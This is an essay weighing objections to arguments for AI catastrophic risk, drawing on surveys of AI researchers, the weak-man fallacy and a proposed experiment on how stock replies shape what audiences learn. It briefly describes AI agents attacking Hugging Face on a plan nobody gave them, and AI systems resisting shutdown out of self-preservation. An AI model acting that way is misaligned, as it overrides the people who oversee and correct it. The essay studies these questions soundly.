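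Others think that only a conscious AI could be dangerous, which denies the premise about agency. Yampolskiy's inventory includes the related objection that AI can't be conscious. Many specialists doubt that current systems are conscious, but this doesn't show that a system must be conscious to be dangerous. A chess program can beat you whether or not it feels anything, and an agent can break into a server in the same way. A philosopher might insist that a system without consciousness can't have *real* goals, but it could still behave exactly as if it had them and do the same damage.

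### Objections that events have weakened

The objection that AI risk is too far off to matter once had respectable support. In 2009 a panel on the long-term future, convened by the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, was skeptical that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Yampolskiy describes skeptics who think superintelligence is hundreds or thousands of years away, and replies that safety research might take even longer. He no longer needs that reply, because few people can look at the mathematical discoveries of 2026 and still be confident that superintelligence is centuries away. Some specialists still argue that present methods will stall before they produce superintelligence. If they are right, developers will need a new method, which could arrive within a few years.

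The objection that AI cannot produce anything new is older than electronic computers. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could not originate anything. Yampolskiy's list includes a modern version, "AI Can't Generate Novel Plans". This year's mathematical discoveries refute it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out a plan that nobody had given them. Even if such systems only recombine what people wrote, as mathematicians also do, a recombined plan can be as dangerous as an original one.

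| Objection | Premise denied | Expert form | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Being clever is not the same as having power" | Catastrophe | Physical and institutional bottlenecks | Real counterpart, but mostly a case for delay |
| "It has no body" | Catastrophe | None beyond the bottleneck argument | The stock reply is enough |
| "Too many things have to go wrong" | None in particular | Conditional probabilities with a reason for each | Supports lower estimates, but not complacency |
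| "Something that intelligent would know better" | Misalignment | Moral truths that would move any rational agent | Weak counterpart that needs three disputed claims |
| "Calculators are superhuman and harmless" | Catastrophe | None, though narrow systems might replace agents | Fails the third condition |
| "Machines have never killed millions" | Catastrophe | None, only general caution about forecasts | Fails the second and third conditions |
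| "Only a conscious AI could be dangerous" | Agency | None, since doubts about AI consciousness are a separate matter | Fails the third condition |
| "It is too far off to matter" | Capability | Present methods may stall | Much weaker than in 2009 |
| "It cannot produce anything new" | Capability | None that fits the results of 2026 | Refuted |

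## Whether stock replies have hidden the stronger objections

When Yampolskiy listed objections to AI risk in 2021, he only named a few that he considered "so weak they are not worth describing". One was "Emus", which refers to Cegłowski's lay version of the objection that being clever is not the same as having power. Readers can't learn from the name that this objection has an expert form, the bottleneck argument, which the usual reply doesn't answer.

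Cases like this support the charge that stock replies have hidden the stronger objections. The charge combines two claims, that advocates don't know the expert versions of these objections and that audiences never hear them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an advocate who knows the bottleneck argument well may still leave it out of a ten-minute talk.

### Misleading people without misquoting anyone

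In an ordinary straw man, a speaker distorts an opponent's argument and refutes the distortion. Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, identified a second form, in which the speaker distorts nothing but chooses a weak opponent, or a weak argument that somebody really made, and refutes that. Philosophers call this a weak man. According to *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008), a weak man misrepresents the strength of the opposition in general, or "the overall state of a debate".

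*Don’t Feed The Trolls* (2014) breaks the weak man into three steps:

1. Select the weakest of the opponent's actual arguments.
2. Defeat it.
3. State or imply a larger conclusion about the opponent or the opponent's position.

Its example is local food. People who favor it argue that it needs less petroleum-based fertilizer, travels a shorter distance and supports nearby farmers. A critic argues that the shorter distance saves very little fuel and calls the whole movement ludicrous. He may be right about the fuel, and he has reported his opponents accurately. He goes wrong only in the third step, when he dismisses the whole movement on the basis of that one argument.

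A speaker who answers a weak objection can imply that it is the strongest one without saying so. A commenter under the blog post *The weak man* explains that an audience unfamiliar with the debate will assume it has just heard the best opposing argument and see no reason to wait for the other side's answer. Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, add that the damage lasts and is hard to notice, because people can detect a misrepresentation only if they already know what an accurate account looks like. For example, someone who hears that nobody can switch off a computer virus may conclude that the off-switch question is settled, and never learn that researchers have spent years on how to build AI that accepts shutdown.

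It is often reasonable to refute a weak argument, because some weak arguments are popular and a discussion goes better once they are out of the way. *Don't Feed The Trolls* mentions a blogger who argued that if gay people could marry, nothing would prevent him from marrying his box turtle. Answering him is fine as long as nobody infers that every argument on his side is as bad. The paper counts a weak man as a fallacy only when the speaker uses it to end the argument too early or to make opponents look incompetent. By this test, the virus comparison is a fair answer to a person who thinks turning off an AI is always as easy as pulling a plug. It becomes a fallacy if the advocate adds, or lets people think, that skeptics have nothing better.

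The same paper describes the opposite mistake, the iron man, in which someone improves a bad argument and credits its author with the improvement. In a television interview, the journalist Lesley Stahl told the Republican politician Eric Cantor that Ronald Reagan had raised taxes, and Cantor wrongly denied it. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that tax rates were lower overall when Reagan left office. That is a better claim, but Cantor hadn't made it, and the defense made Stahl look mistaken when she was right. People who accuse advocates of hiding the stronger objections make the same mistake if they credit someone who says "just unplug it" with the reasoning behind the off-switch game.

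### What AI experts have heard of

The lay objections are common among people who build AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who took part rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists.

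| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
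| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers fall into two clusters. In one, people who thought we can always turn AIs off also tended to see them as tools and consider the risks overstated. In the other, people expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from safety research. One was scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew it well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. The gap was smaller for instrumental convergence. Of those who knew that idea, 29 percent expected future AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41 percent of those who didn't.

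These gaps are less reliable than they look, because only about 10 percent of the people Field contacted responded, and people with strong views may have been more likely to respond. The data on safety researchers are the weakest. Probably only seven of them rated the statements, since every average for the group is a whole number of sevenths (1.29 is 9/7, and 4.71 is 33/7), although Field gives their share as 9 percent, or about ten people out of 111. Most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship program in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. If one of the seven had strongly agreed that we can always turn AIs off instead of strongly disagreeing, the group's average would have risen from 1.29 to 1.86.

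A group this small can also affect the comparison between 15 and 41 percent. About 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and 15 percent of 26 is four people. The seven safety researchers' average is too low for any of them to have agreed with the statement. If all seven were among the 26, four of the other 19 agreed, or 21 percent. That is still about half the rate among people who knew less, but with only 19 people the difference could easily be due to chance.

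The paper's abstract also understates how many of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. It puts the share at 21 percent, but in the results that is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 16 percent or so knew a little about it, and the remaining 63 percent had either never heard of it or only heard of it. So at least 37 percent had heard of it, and probably quite a few more.

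### Whether unfamiliarity causes doubt

Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with its premises. Yampolskiy goes further, and thinks it is hard for a sharp person to study the best work on AI risk and remain unconvinced.

People who doubt the risk may not bother to read about it, which would explain the figures just as well. Suppose 50 researchers are worried about AI and 50 are skeptical. Half of the worried ones read the safety literature, but only a tenth of the skeptics do, and nobody changes their mind. Of the 30 who read it, 5 are skeptical (17 percent), compared with 45 of the 70 who don't (64 percent). A survey would find skepticism much less common among readers, even though reading had no effect.

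Field's results also suggest why skeptics might not read about AI safety. Only 27 percent of respondents thought existing methods could produce AGI, and academics rated this statement much lower than safety researchers did (2.40 compared with 3.57). Someone who thinks existing methods will never produce AGI has little reason to learn how to supervise it.

Field argues that skeptics don't fundamentally disagree, citing the 77 percent who agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 percent agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements. A person can think a danger deserves attention and still reject a premise of the short argument.

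Giving people something to read is a better way to test whether unfamiliarity causes doubt. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by Russell, by the computer scientist Bill Joy and by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Afterwards respondents were slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that skeptics just need to hear the arguments. Each person read one short text, and only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect.

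Some of the people who left written comments had clearly thought about what they read. One complained that the text simply extended a trend line, and argued that by the same logic Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, would eventually give us transistors smaller than any length that makes sense in physics. This is a reasoned objection to the premise about capability, and learning about scalable oversight wouldn't remove it.

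Whichever explanation is right, Field's survey tests whether skeptics know the safety literature, which is the reverse of the charge against advocates. He asked respondents about terms from that literature, but he didn't ask the safety researchers whether they could explain the skeptics' best arguments. The safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about some machine-learning concepts, such as Markov random fields, but that tells us very little, since the case for alignment by default can be understood without them.

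### What researchers object to once someone explains the argument

Vael Gates's interviews come closer to showing what skeptical experts think. Gates talked to 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022 and published some of the conversations in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022). Gates chose nearly all of the researchers from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. In the interviews, Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous, and that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off.

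The researchers were divided. At some point in the conversation, 55 of them accepted the first argument and 58 rejected it, which means that a fair number did both. Those who rejected it gave reasons such as these:

- Developers will solve the problem in the normal course of their work.
- People will test AI systems and add safeguards before releasing them.
- Nobody would design an AI's objective in a way that causes the problem.
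- Alignment doesn't have to be perfect.
- Humans have alignment problems too.

Objections to the second argument were similar. Researchers most often answered that nobody would design the objective that way, or that humans or other AIs would be watching.

Several of these are early versions of expert positions. The first two are the case for iterative correction, and the fourth is close to Carlsmith's view that an AI with strange motives need not be a catastrophe. The third is weaker, because developers have often accidentally rewarded the wrong thing. We can't tell from the counts how many researchers backed up their objections with a mechanism. The exact numbers also aren't very reliable, because one person assigned most of the labels and Gates skipped some questions when an interviewee seemed uninterested.

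In the interviews, 30 of the 55 researchers who accepted the first argument had never heard of AI alignment. People who had heard of it were only a little more likely to accept the argument. Many researchers therefore accept the argument as soon as someone explains it, which supports Field. But about 40 never accepted it, even after the explanation, so unfamiliarity can't be the reason they objected.

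Five or six months later, about half of those interviewed said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent had done something new at work because of it. Field's short texts had no such effect. In a long conversation, a researcher can raise the objection that actually bothers him, and the interviewer can answer it. But the interviews had no comparison group, and people may have wanted to be polite to an interviewer who had taken an interest in them.

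The connection between the two studies shows how a strong objection can become a weak one without anyone intending it. Field got his nine statements from 42 of the interviews. He used the language model Claude to extract the researchers' objections and counterarguments, then rewrote the most common ones as single sentences. A view discussed at length in an interview could end up as the claim that we can "always just turn off" our AIs. A specialist who believes developers can build AI that accepts shutdown might well disagree with that sentence because of the words "always" and "just". Anyone who writes a list of common questions for the public has to shorten objections in the same way.

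### How published replies treat the people who object

Some published replies treat objectors as people to cure. Yampolskiy thinks education is the only way to reduce denial of AI risk. He collects countermeasures from earlier work on misinformation, including creating "reputation costs" and inoculating people with advance warnings. He also complains that some skeptics attack a straw man because they have met only the weaker arguments for AI risk. He is probably right about some of them, but he doesn't consider that advocates who have met only the weaker objections are also attacking a straw man.

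He does give skeptics some credit. He calls them smart and ethical, says earlier skeptics corrected the wild optimism of early AI research, and accepts that doubt about future superintelligence is more reasonable than doubt about the harms of existing systems. He also suggests letting juries of scientists from other fields judge the evidence, because safety researchers have biases too. That would be a good way to bring out the strongest objections, but the jury would need to hear from better skeptics than the ones he lists.

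The longer survey that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy published in 2023 does include expert versions of the objections. They quote Rohin Shah's expectation that AI systems will fail in smaller ways before they fail in ways that could cause extinction, and that developers will learn from the smaller failures. They reply that "This is not necessarily true", that nobody knows how fast AI will advance or how it might fail, and that it is prudent to prepare for the worst. Shah could agree with all of this, since his optimistic estimate still left a 10 percent chance of disaster, which is ample reason to prepare. So Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy plainly knew the stronger objection, and a careful reader can find it in their survey, but it appears under a heading that calls it an illusion, and their reply doesn't address it.

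Russell is kinder to objectors. He grants that some quick solutions come close to the real problem, and he asks for "a public debate of the highest quality". He gave advocates their most popular line about the off switch, the one about fetching the coffee, and he also helped develop a leading expert answer to it when he co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game" with three others. So he, at least, knew about that answer. But people who hear only the coffee line learn why a machine would resist being switched off without learning that Russell thinks people could build one that wouldn't.

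Yudkowsky and Soares leave many of their answers to their book's online supplement. MIRI describes the extended discussions there as covering background and details that "weren't essential to the book". Those discussions include some of the best replies to expert objections, such as those about whether an AI would care about us a little and whether developers are already making AIs nice. The supplement is free to read, so Yudkowsky and Soares aren't concealing anything, but people who read only the book will miss much of the argument with the specialists. It would be useful to know how many readers go on to the website.

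### What advocates argue about among themselves

Advocates who read the forums where they argue very likely know the expert forms of these objections. Christiano's exchange with Soares and Belrose's with Byrnes were both public. An edition of Shah's Alignment Newsletter, which many safety researchers read, summarized conversations with four researchers, including Shah, who expected AI to become safe "by default" and found the traditional arguments for AI risk relatively unconvincing.

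Advocates have also given such criticism a platform. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom led, hosted a page for an interview in which Garfinkel spent more than two hours going through the classic arguments, many of them from Bostrom's book. In July 2022 a post called "Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety" received 293 points on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who do or fund AI risk work discuss it. A second skeptical post that week got 216 points, and a community trying to hide strong objections would be unlikely to vote them up.

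But these debates are open mainly to people who already know where to look. A newcomer who hears the short argument won't go on to read the comments under a post from 2023. Some of the debate isn't public at all. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, notes that many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI labs.

Weak objections can also mislead people inside the field. In an interview that AI Impacts published, an anonymous alignment researcher was confident of not having been fooled by bad arguments, partly because "the quality of the dismissals is just so poor". Poor dismissals are good evidence only if better objections, had they existed, would have reached the researcher. Most people aren't specialists, so suppose that 99 out of 100 objections an advocate hears come from laypeople. She will then hear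 mostly poor dismissals whether or not the short argument is sound, so they should hardly affect her confidence in it. She would learn much more by checking whether she can answer the five best critics she can find.

### Whether mentioning the other side persuades people

If stating an objection makes people more skeptical, an advocate has a motive to leave the strong ones out. Psychologists have studied this for decades by comparing one-sided messages, which present only the speaker's case, with two-sided messages, which also mention the opposing case. *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive* describes a review in which Daniel O'Keefe combined 107 such studies, with 20,111 participants, and found that two-sided messages were more persuasive overall.

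This holds only if the speaker also rebuts the opposing case. A message that raises an objection and leaves it unanswered tends to persuade fewer people than one that doesn't mention it. The effects are also small. Across 30 message-design choices that researchers have studied, such as whether to use humor or tell a story, the typical effect is a correlation of about 0.10, which is roughly the difference between persuading 55 people out of 100 and persuading 45. For nearly all of these choices, the option that usually works better could easily do worse in the next study.

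This research gives advocates a selfish reason to discuss objections, but not necessarily the best ones. A stock reply is already a two-sided message, because it states an objection and rebuts it. An advocate who cares only about persuading people should choose an objection that sounds serious but has a decisive answer. She should avoid one like the bottleneck argument, which an honest speaker has to admit she can't fully answer. So the research may give advocates more reason to rebut a weak man than to ignore objections or discuss the strongest ones candidly.

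*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested a message about AI risk that included an expert objection. Soares argued at Harvard for 13 minutes that AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and the AI safety community. One was that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human data. In the audience, 89 people answered the same survey questions before and after the event.

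Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies develop it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The effect depended strongly on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
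| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the one about human data. If so, we'd expect this result when people who can judge a stronger objection hear it. But the 20 percent is two people, and either could have had another reason. The newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by an average of 0.8 on a five-point scale. People who have just become more confident may feel less need to look for the other side, though the survey didn't measure that.

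We can't tell from the event whether stating the objections helped, because no other audience heard a one-sided version of the talk. The audience had also chosen to attend a lecture about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares was studying the effect of his own speech. Still, one result conflicts with Field's. Before the event, people who had heard a lot about AI risk gave about the same estimates as people who had heard little. If unfamiliarity were a major cause of doubt, the newcomers should have started out more skeptical, though perhaps skeptical newcomers don't go to such lectures.

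### How to measure concealment

None of these studies measures concealment directly. Field and Gates recorded what experts believe, while Kestin and Soares recorded whether a talk changed people's estimates. To measure concealment, a researcher would have to check what the audience thinks the other side's best argument is, and whether the stock reply makes people less likely to discover a better one. An audience that hears no objections won't meet the expert version either, so a stock reply hides something only if it leaves people further from the expert version of the objection than if the advocate hadn't mentioned the objection.

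An experiment could test this with people who are new to the subject. Everyone would read the same short argument, and a computer would then randomly assign each person to one of four groups:

| Group | What people read next |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing |
| B | "We can turn it off", answered with the comparison to a computer virus |
| C | The same as B, plus a sentence saying that some specialists defend a stronger version |
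| D | The case that developers can build AI that accepts shutdown, and the best reply to it |

Afterwards, everyone would rate how strong they expect specialists' best objection to be. They would also get a link to an article making the expert case for shutdown, and the researchers would count how many people open it. A week later, everyone would read a summary of that case and judge whether anything they had read earlier answered it.

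If stock replies hide the stronger objections, people in group B should open the article less often than people in group A, and many of them should think the virus comparison refutes it. If the two groups open it equally often, the stock reply leaves people uninformed but doesn't discourage them from finding out more. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 40 percent in group A to 30 percent in group B, the researchers would need about 350 people in each group. An ordinary online survey could recruit the 1,400 people needed for all four groups.

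Separately, researchers could test how well advocates understand the stronger objections. They could ask people who give talks on AI risk to write the best case for alignment by default, or for iterative correction, as one of its defenders would. They would mix these with cases written by real defenders and ask other defenders to tell them apart. If those defenders can do no better than guess, the advocates understand the position well enough to argue for it. The advocates tested should include local organizers and podcast hosts as well as the few researchers who argue on the forums, since most audiences hear the short argument from someone who has never written a paper about it.

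Group C may be the most useful in practice. If the one added sentence led people to open the article as often as group A did, advocates could keep their stock replies without hiding the stronger objections, and each talk would be only about five seconds longer.
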